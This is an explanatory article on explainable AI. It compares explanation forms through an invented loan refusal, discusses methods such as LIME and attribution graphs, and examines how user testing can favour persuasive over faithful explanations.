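# Choosing the form of an AI explanation: user bias, persuasion, and the trade-off between transparency and intelligibility

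## What explanations of AI systems are and what users do with them

An explanation of an AI system is an account given to a person of why the system produced a particular output or how it works in general. A bank may have to give one to an applicant it has turned down. A doctor may want one before acting on a computed risk score, and an engineer may need one to find out why a program keeps misreading a certain kind of X-ray. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of building and studying such explanations.

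MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). Its developers had written its rules by hand, so the program could display the ones behind a diagnosis. Most current systems instead use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit past examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and often nobody can work them out from the parameters.

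### Models people can read and models they cannot

Some learned models are small enough for a person to follow. Under the strict test Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person should be able to start with the input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Whether a model passes depends more on its size than its type. A linear model, which adds up weighted factors, fails once it has thousands of them, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules.

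Large neural networks are far too complex for people to understand directly. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million parameters that performs around 10 billion operations to classify one picture. Developers usually leave such a model unchanged and add a second procedure that produces explanations afterwards, which is known as post-hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This simple model is an explanation model, meaning that it approximates the complex one in order to explain it, in LIME's case only for inputs close to the original. Martens and colleagues see some irony in using another algorithm to remedy the complexity of the first.

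Claims that a model is readable by design also need checking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some parts of its input more than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

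Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global explanation describes how the system behaves across all cases. One person can need both. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when starting to use it, and an explanation of its reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient. Generalising from a local explanation is risky. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the most influence on a classification and may look very different if a single pixel changes.

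### One refused loan in five forms

An invented loan decision illustrates the main forms of explanation. A lender's system starts every applicant at 50 points, adds or subtracts points, and approves those who finish with at least 40. For one applicant, the points change as follows.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 50 |
| Debt | −30 |
| Missed payments | −25 |
| Income | +18 |
| Job tenure | +12 |
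| Account age | +8 |
| Recent enquiries | −7 |
| Savings | +6 |
| Postcode | −5 |
| **Final score** | **27** |

The score is 13 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

**The full formula.** The lender could send the whole sum: 50 − 30 − 25 + 18 + 12 + 8 − 7 + 6 − 5 = 27, which is less than 40. The applicant can check the arithmetic and see that postcode took off 5 points, which they may well want to object to. The sum is still a local explanation, because it leaves out the rule that turns a given amount of debt into −30. A global explanation would give those rules for all eight factors. A neural network has no such sum to copy out, so a list of contributions would have to come from a post-hoc method. SHAP, one of the most popular, calculates each input's share by averaging the difference it makes across all possible combinations of the other inputs.

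The notice could be **a two-factor list**, such as "debt; missed payments". American lenders have long sent notices like this because US credit law requires them to give the principal reasons for a refusal. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, in the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, giving more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", and lenders need not describe how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

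There is more than one way to choose the two factors. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of people who only just passed. Suppose those people lose 28 points for debt and 5 for missed payments, and gain 30 for income. Compared with them, this applicant scores 2 points lower on debt, 20 lower on missed payments and 12 lower on income. The notice would now read "missed payments; income", even though income raised the applicant's score by 18.

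A **counterfactual** describes a change that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduces the form with a lender who refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant here needed 13 more points. Losing 17 points for debt instead of 30 would have been enough, as would losing 12 for missed payments instead of 25. Removing the penalties for both postcode and recent enquiries would have brought the score to 39, one point too few.

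A counterfactual links the outcome to facts about the applicant without describing the system's internal workings, so a lender can offer one without disclosing the model. It is also the form of explanation that looks most like advice, and as advice it can mislead. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that people cannot change one factor while keeping the others fixed. If this applicant moved to a better-paid job, gaining 13 points for income but losing the 12 points for job tenure, the score would rise by only one point, to 28.

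**Similar past cases.** The lender could instead show three earlier applicants with similar debts and payment records: two it refused, with scores of 24 and 29, and one it approved, with a score of 41. Lipton notes that doctors reason this way when they cite case studies to support a treatment. *Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that examples are more accessible than lists of feature contributions, plots and logical rules, which require numeracy and practice in reading graphs and were designed for engineers and data scientists. However, the applicant has to work out alone what distinguished the approved case from the refused ones. Martens and colleagues warn that showing real customers' cases may also expose those customers' details.

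An explanation can be a paragraph of prose: "We are unable to offer you this loan. Your existing debts are high and your record shows missed payments. Your income and steady employment counted in your favour, but they did not outweigh these concerns." Every sentence is true of the decision, but the paragraph contains no numbers and does not mention the applicant's postcode.

A person could have written the prose explanation from the table, but a separate model often writes such explanations. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. The second model's explanations might not describe what the first was doing, even if they sounded plausible. Language models have since made prose easier to produce. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses them to write rationales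 that follow a template, for single predictions and for a whole prediction task.

Besides these five forms, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists concept explanations, which link an output to something people recognise, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. It also treats readable explanation models as a separate type and notes that many methods combine several types.

### What people want an explanation for

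*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports that people ask why one thing happened instead of another and are satisfied with one or two of the many causes. A rejected loan applicant, for example, asks why the lender said no instead of yes. Which causes satisfy the applicant depends on what they mean to do next.

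A loan officer who can override the system has to decide whether to follow its score. To do that, the officer needs signs that this particular score could be wrong, such as a large deduction for missed payments when the bank record shows none.

The applicant may want to contest the refusal, and in some places the law supports this. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough to meet that standard, but it might be enough to state how far different personal data would have changed the result.

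An applicant who accepts the refusal and wants to do better next time has a different need. Barocas and colleagues treat a list of principal reasons as a justification, on the view that people deserve to know what counted against them. They treat a counterfactual as guidance for the next attempt, though it can leave out a factor that weighed heavily in the decision.

Developers want explanations to help them debug. They can use far more detail than an applicant can, and they look for patterns across many cases, such as a deduction that appears whenever a data field is blank. Researchers have served developers best. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorted 58 publications by the needs they addressed, and found that 21 dealt with debugging or improving a model and 7 with contesting a decision.

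Finally, a manager or regulator may have to judge whether anyone should use the system at all. Knowing that one applicant lost five points for their postcode helps little with this. A regulator would want to know how postcode affects scores across all applicants and whether it is a proxy for ethnicity, which requires a global explanation. Selective local explanations can make the judgment harder. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman what income and job tenure would have got her the loan, but withholds the equally correct counterfactual that she would have got it if she were a man.

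The same authors list five purposes for explanations, the first of which is greater acceptance and adoption of the system. This is mainly a goal of whoever supplies the system, and an explanation can achieve it even when the output is wrong.

### Terms for judging an explanation

Transparency is how much an explanation shows of how the system actually works. Intelligibility is how well the intended user can understand and use what it shows. Simplifying an explanation usually means dropping detail, so making it more intelligible often makes it less transparent. For example, the full formula behind a loan decision is more transparent than a paragraph of prose explaining the decision, but less intelligible to many applicants.

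Fidelity measures how closely an explanation model's outputs match the system's. If a two-factor model of the lender's system reaches the same decision on 95 applications out of 100, its fidelity is 95%. Faithfulness depends on whether the explanation names what actually produced the output. If income and postcode are closely correlated among the lender's customers, an explanation model could use income where the system uses postcode, match its decisions on nearly every application, and still give people the wrong reason.

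Natural language autoencoders, a recent method, describe a language model's internal states in English. One copy of the model writes a description of a state, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that description. The description passes if the rebuilt state is close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that passing this test shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state. The description can still be wrong about what the state does.

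Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the system's real reasoning.

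They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would signal right answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works. An explanation can therefore help people decide well without reporting the system's reasons, so the two need separate tests.

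Users rely on an AI system's output when they follow it, wholly or in part. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Explanations can increase overreliance through cognitive biases, which are regular patterns of error in human judgement, such as a tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests.

The form of explanation that users find easiest or most convincing may not be the one that improves their judgement. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, tested this with 8,860 adults, who had to accept or challenge the decisions of a credit algorithm that sometimes erred. Participants who saw only an overview of the data available to the algorithm judged 82% of the decisions correctly. Groups that learned more about how the algorithm used the data scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower, yet more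 of their members felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The differences are modest and come from five made-up applications. Even so, a lender that chose the explanation that made customers feel most confident would not have chosen the one that led to the most correct judgements.

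## Why a complete explanation is hard to understand

Gilpin and colleagues point out that developers can always explain a neural network completely by publishing every parameter and mathematical operation. At one operation per second, a reader would need more than 300 years to check how the image classifier ResNet processes a single picture.

A one-line explanation has the opposite fault. "It recognises dogs by their fur" is easy to follow, but it gives a reader little idea of what the network would do with a shaved poodle or a fur coat. Gilpin and colleagues see the main difficulty facing explainable AI as making explanations both easy to understand and complete. An explanation has to be simple enough to understand, in words that mean something to the user. It is more complete if it lets the user anticipate the network's behaviour in more situations. Making an explanation more complete usually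 makes it harder to understand, and simplifying it usually makes it less complete.

### The curve from readable to complete

Gilpin and colleagues propose judging an explanation method across its whole range, from its most intelligible explanations to its most complete. One method might explain better than another when both are limited to five factors but worse when both are allowed twenty, and a comparison at five would miss this. Their reasons are partly ethical, because explanations can be simplified to win trust.

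Explanation models suit this kind of test because researchers can count the factors in one, measure its fidelity, and repeat the measurement with a larger or smaller one. Some methods do well mainly on either fidelity or simplicity. DeepRED, for example, converts a neural network into a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests. Its trees follow the network closely but can be very large.

The refused loan application has its own curve. Its eight factors moved the score by a total of 111 points, ignoring plus and minus signs. The table adds the factors to the explanation one at a time, starting with the largest, and shows the score a reader would calculate from the starting 50 points and the factors listed so far.

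| Factors listed | Latest addition | Share of the 111 points | Score a reader would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt | 27% | 20 |
| 2 | Missed payments | 50% | −5 |
| 3 | Income | 66% | 13 |
| 4 | Job tenure | 77% | 25 |
| 5 | Account age | 84% | 33 |
| 6 | Recent enquiries | 90% | 26 |
| 7 | Savings | 95% | 32 |
| 8 | Postcode | 100% | 27 |

The two largest factors account for 55 points, about half the total, and the four largest account for 85, about 77%. An estimate based on those four is within two points of the true score of 27, but adding a fifth factor makes it less accurate, so a longer list does not always give a closer approximation.

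Postcode comes last because it moved the score least. A list that shows only the largest factors will omit it, although it may be the factor the applicant most wants to challenge. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes this as a weakness of fixed formats, which always show the most significant factors even when the user is interested in another one. An interactive explanation would let the applicant ask about postcode directly.

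### How LIME sets the balance

LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of a case, turns the trade-off into a formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the system, G is a family of simple models, such as all linear models that use a given set of factors, and each g is one candidate from that family. L measures how badly the candidate matches the system near x, and Ω measures how complicated the candidate is. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the candidate with the smallest sum of L and Ω, and ξ(x) is that candidate.

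To calculate L, LIME takes the difference between the system's output and the candidate's for each altered copy, squares it, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The weight, πₓ, is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. An identical copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ about 0.37, and one at 2σ about 0.02. Mistakes far from the case therefore add little to L, so the explanation can be accurate locally and wrong elsewhere.

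The size of the penalty can change which explanation the applicant gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best two-factor candidate has a loss of 0.30, the best four-factor candidate 0.10 and the best eight-factor candidate 0.08. If each factor adds a penalty of 0.02, the totals are 0.34, 0.18 and 0.24, and the applicant gets the four-factor explanation. If each factor adds 0.15, the totals are 0.60, 0.70 and 1.28, and the applicant gets the two-factor explanation.

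In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues use a cruder penalty, which is zero for up to K factors and infinite beyond that, so K is a limit on length. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but they keep it constant in their experiments and leave other values to future work. The formula finds the most faithful explanation of a given length, but someone still has to decide what length a reader can handle.

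A short explanation can be enough to expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one output showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. People could see from this, without the full list of weights, that the classifier would fail on messages from other sources.

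LIME cannot reveal some other faults, however long its explanation is. For images, its factors are patches of the picture, which it either keeps or greys out. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can show that it relies on the sepia tone. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the system behaves very irregularly even close to the case. They suggest estimating the faithfulness of each explanation and showing the estimate to the user. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) adds that LIME does not check whether its simple model reaches the same decision as the system in the original case. A rejected loan applicant could therefore receive an explanation based on a model that would have approved the loan.

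### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish an explanation's soundness, the extent to which each part of it is true of the system, from its completeness, the extent to which it describes all of the system. An explanation can fall short of the full account in either respect. "Debt; missed payments" is a sound explanation of the lender's system, but it is incomplete because it omits six factors. An explanation that named income instead of postcode might cover just as much of the system but be unsound.

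They tested the distinction on their own music recommender. The program found 15 listeners with tastes similar to the user's and took artists from their playlists. It then used 100 decision trees to vote on whether the user would like a given song. Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs. The participants had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

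Each participant received one of four sets of explanations. The researchers lowered soundness by explaining the choice of song with a simpler model than the one the program used. They lowered completeness by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out other information.

| Soundness and completeness | How the sheets explained the song | What else they showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
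| Both high | Sample of the 100 real trees | 15 listeners, certainty score, flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores for understanding; most trust |
| Both medium | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 listeners, certainty score | Most scores near the bottom |
| High soundness, low completeness | Sample of the 100 real trees | 5 listeners | Among the worst scores; effort seemed less worthwhile |
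| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single feature | 15 listeners, certainty score, flow chart of the whole process | Second-best average score; least trust |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. They found the reverse, and concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. Participants with highly complete explanations named more of the features the recommender used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). But people who saw the detailed trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often, and they looked at the flow chart less.

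People lost trust in the one-feature tree because it was too simple. One participant could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness but never energy. Participants also did not clearly distinguish accuracy from completeness. Their ratings of their explanations on these two qualities differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

At some point, every participant also thought the recommender had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) say designers should anticipate such unsupported inferences, and propose pairing explanations so that one fills gaps left by the other.

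This was a small qualitative study with four or five people in each group. It scored understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, which may favour people who were given more facts to repeat. Participants also worked through the explanations with a researcher beside them, in sessions of up to two hours. A loan applicant reading the same explanation in a letter at home may give up.

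### What slows readers down

LIME's limit on length treats every extra factor as equally hard to take in. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether some kinds of complexity are harder than others. They wrote sets of rules that recommended food in one version and medicine in the other, both for imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might be that when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or when the alien is calm, it wants dairy or vegetables.

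Participants used the rules for three tasks: predicting a recommendation (simulation), checking one (verification), and working out whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong (counterfactual). The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments. They excluded those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes over one answer, which left 52 to 70 people in each experiment.

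Adding new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules, slowed people most, lengthening response times by around 20 seconds. Lengthening the rules or adding more added around 10 seconds, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas. Repeating the same conditions in several rules changed response times by a few seconds at most, and the effect was not significant.

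In the experiments, naming a concept and defining it on a separate line made people slower, by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine, than spelling it out wherever it was needed. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, just as people remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily once they see them as CIA, FBI and NSA. They suggest that readers may have lost time going between two lines, and leave open whether familiar concepts would do better. A lender that replaces "how much of your available credit you are using" with "credit utilisation" saves words, but an applicant who does not know the term may take longer to understand it.

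None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected how many answers people got right, but the type of question did. People made more errors on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. The study told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed and excluded those who struggled with the practice questions. In pilot studies, participants under time pressure were much less accurate. Lage and colleagues therefore expect complexity to cause errors when time is short, as it may be for a loan officer with a queue of applications.

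Showing the detail gradually may reduce the burden. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summary and detailed explanations of a system's training data in a user study. People who could open the detail in steps took in significantly more detail than people given summaries, yet reported a similar mental load. Showing the same detail all at once did not consistently help people criticise the system better than a summary did. Participants still found the summaries more comfortable.

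### Models small enough to read

An explainer has to trade completeness against intelligibility only if the system is too complex to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that many important decisions don't require such a complex system. If the whole model fits on a page, a complete explanation of it is also readable.

She first argues that an explanation model that matched the original perfectly would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler one must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. This argument applies best to explanation models that have to cover many cases, but for a single applicant, the lender's sum of eight contributions is exact.

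Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A machine-learning program called CORELS produced three rules that performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
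- any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise they predict no arrest. The three rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes than COMPAS does. If staff enter 1% of its inputs wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

The comparison is weaker evidence against complex machine learning than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a closer test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the data. One of the readable models won a prize. It was an additive model, which sums separate contributions as the invented lender's scorecard does.

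Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect readable models in other fields. Limited data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. She presents this as a theory that would explain the results so far, and finding the simple model can still be difficult. CORELS looks for the rules with the smallest sum of error and a penalty for length, much as LIME does for explanations. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, it adds a rule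 only if that rule removes at least one percentage point of error. This search is computationally hard, and Rudin accepts that many organisations lack analysts trained to build such models. Companies that charge for each prediction also have little reason to publish three rules that anyone could use for free.

Rudin's case has drawn other replies, and some of the arguments against it predate her paper. Two years earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had defended explanation methods that work on any system, because many of the best classifiers were not readable and such methods would also work on future ones. Rudin's strongest examples use tables with meaningful columns, such as age or debt, and none of her examples is a large language model. She grants that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. For images, she offers a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a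 picture with typical heads or feathers from its training examples. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on, but harder to train.

Lage and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found larger models were sometimes easier to understand. Rudin describes one way this can happen. A lender could have hundreds of rules, each enough to refuse a loan, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The complete set might run to several pages, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one rule that applied, because that rule fully justifies the refusal.

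This works less well for other questions. To explain an approval, the lender would have to show that none of the rules applied. An applicant who wants to be approved next time needs to know every rule that counted against them, because fixing one problem leaves the others.

### Simplified maps of a language model

Researchers have no three-rule substitute for a large language model, so they simplify their description of what it does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, maps the steps that lead a model to its next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Making this map, called an attribution graph, involves several rounds of simplification.

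The first is to replace some of the model's parts. A language model consists mainly of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for these blocks made of features, which are units that more often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". The largest substitute for a small research model had 10 million features. The model with this substitute had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

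For each prompt, the researchers then add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the result match the original exactly. They also fix the attention at its values from the original run. The graph shows the active features as nodes, with arrows for how much each contributes to the next. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the nodes and arrows that least influence the output. Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand and label each group.

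Such a graph can be informative. In the one for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path combines the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. Together they give 95. The team tested this by suppressing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

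Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much completeness a graph loses when it is pruned, which gives a curve of the kind Gilpin and colleagues proposed. Their completeness score estimates how much of the input to the graph's most important nodes comes from features still in the graph, and it counts error nodes and pruned nodes as missing. The figures below are for a single prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym.

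| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little, but pruning it from 55 to 27 loses three times as much while removing far fewer nodes. Across prompts, the default pruning setting typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

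The score takes attention as given, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the graph explains 70% of the model's computation. Sometimes the important part of the computation happens in the attention. In one example, the model correctly chose B, 1945, from three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features for the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

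Error nodes also hide parts of the computation. When a prompt asked for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal because almost every node on the garbled words was an error node. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the suppression of a feature explains the answer. The substitute parts may work differently from the originals, so the researchers compared how both respond to the same disturbance. The responses were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

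When Anthropic released its software two months later, its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps. A year after that, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still called the output of such tools complex, and introduced the method for putting a model's internal states into English.

Other researchers have automated the grouping and labelling. *ADAG* (2026) presents a program that traces the contributions of a model's own neurons, sorts them into groups and describes each group. It leaves the model's calculation unchanged, so it avoids the mismatch between a substitute's answers and the model's. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ask a language model to group features based on their descriptions. They tested this on questions with an intermediate step, like identifying Texas as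 the state containing Dallas before naming its capital. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. On automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people.

Automation saves a lot of work, but a tidy label can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from samples of text. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could correct the label by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They expect labels to be less reliable for features involved in refusing requests, which nobody can check against a complete list of cases.

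## How testing explanations on people can favour persuasion over accuracy

Researchers can decide how much detail a reader can handle by testing several explanations on people and keeping the one that does best. Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that this could make explanations steadily more convincing and less accurate, even if every researcher involved wanted the opposite.

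Herman's position paper was presented at a symposium of the NIPS machine-learning conference and reports no experiment. Herman withdrew it from the preprint server in 2019, unhappy with how it presented the ideas and hoping to publish a longer version. Gilpin and colleagues had already drawn on it by then, and Jacovi and Goldberg did so in 2020.

### How a bias could build up

Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which have the greatest fidelity their type allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or limits.

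An explanation is compared only with others of its type, so a short one can still be descriptive. Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants to explain its system with a model that uses only two factors. The best such model has a fidelity of 95%, so it is descriptive even though it ignores six factors. If the lender instead uses a different pair of factors, with a fidelity of only 88%, because applicants find it easier to accept, the explanation is persuasive, even if nobody at the lender meant to deceive anyone.

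Explanation methods are not designed to optimise what user studies measure. A method such as LIME looks for the simple model that best matches the system. A user study might measure how well people predict the system's outputs, or how much they like the explanation. Those results depend partly on the explanation and partly on the reader's memory, tastes and beliefs, so researchers cannot tell from a high score alone which of these produced it.

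*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people find it easier to predict a model's decisions when those decisions match their expectations. Most people would guess that a lender refuses applicants with heavy debts and missed payments, so they would predict such a refusal correctly after reading almost any explanation, or none. People given an accurate explanation of a postcode penalty would have to predict its effect without help from their beliefs.

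Researchers then publish the methods that scored well, and others imitate those methods. Individual participants' quirks tend to cancel out in a study, but a bias that most people share does not, so it can pass from one method to the next. Herman suspects that formal measures of simplicity could also pass on such a bias. A researcher who counts the rules in an explanation may still be measuring what people find easy or pleasant, even without showing it to anyone.

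A field could lose transparency without anyone noticing or choosing it, as some invented figures show. One team publishes a method that matches the system in 95% of cases, and users rate it 60 out of 100. A second team's version raises the rating to 72 but matches in only 91% of cases. A third team builds on that version and raises the rating to 80, but the match falls to 86%. The second and third teams can each report a clear gain for users and a small drop in accuracy, yet the third method contradicts the system nearly three times as often as the first.

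### Herman's two remedies

Herman's first proposal is to build the most accurate explanation available and only then adapt it to the user. For example, a developer could approximate a system with a decision tree 40 levels deep, then cut it to 10 levels so that a reader follows at most 10 tests to reach a decision.

The developer still has the deeper tree and can measure how much accuracy the shorter one loses. If the 40-level tree agrees with the system on 97% of cases and the 10-level tree on 89%, shortening the explanation reduced agreement by eight percentage points. The developer could give an auditor the long version and an applicant the short one. Anthropic's researchers similarly measured how much completeness their attribution graphs lost at each level of pruning.

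This remedy has limits. The 40-level tree is itself an approximation, and a direct search for the best 10-level tree might find one more accurate than the cut-down version. The developer could also keep cutting the tree until users were happiest. Keeping the two steps separate shows how much accuracy this would lose, but does not prevent it.

Herman's other proposal adds the user's expectations to the formula that selects the explanation:

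total loss = fidelity loss + C × (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

The method picks the explanation with the lowest total. C is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the user's expectations count. When C is 0, they have no effect, and the method picks the descriptive explanation.

Suppose a loan officer expects the system to give an applicant a 90% chance of approval. Explanation A predicts 35% and explanation B predicts 68%. Their gaps from the officer's expectation are 0.55 and 0.22, or about 0.30 and 0.05 when squared. B is closer to what the officer expects, but A follows the system more closely, with a fidelity loss of 0.04 compared with 0.10 for B.

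| C | Total for A | Total for B | Explanation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.100 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.105 | A |
| 0.24 | 0.112 | 0.112 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.190 | 0.125 | B |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.150 | B |

The totals are equal when 0.04 + 0.30C = 0.10 + 0.05C, which gives C = 0.24. Above that value, the officer gets the less accurate explanation because it is closer to what the officer already thought.

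The advantage over ordinary user testing is that the pull towards the user's view is expressed as a number, C. A regulator could ask the lender what value of C it used, or set C to zero and see how the explanation changes. In a user study, the same pull can affect which method is chosen without appearing in the results.

But any value of C above zero still rewards agreement with the user. Because the gap is squared, the reward matters most when the user and the system are furthest apart, which is often when the user most needs an accurate explanation. If the officer expected approval only because they had overlooked the missed payments, explanation B would make that mistake harder to notice. LIME's length penalty doesn't have this effect, because it depends only on the number of factors in the explanation, not on what the reader believes about them.

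### Keeping human judgement out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg cite Herman for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, but they apply it more strictly. Herman's formula gives the user's expectations a weight of their own, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude any human judgement of an explanation's quality. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

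They also rule out comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct, because an explanation has to account for a system's mistakes as well as its successes. If a program misreads an X-ray because of a label in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation should highlight the label, even though no doctor would look there for a diagnosis.

*CAuSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining classifiers in words, gives an example of the conflict. One of its explanations, "yes because it is black and white", matched the classifier's answer but was less plausible. Such explanations can score lower when compared with ones people wrote, because a classifier need not reason as people do. The method measures faithfulness by whether the explanation leads to the classifier's answer, which is closer to fidelity.

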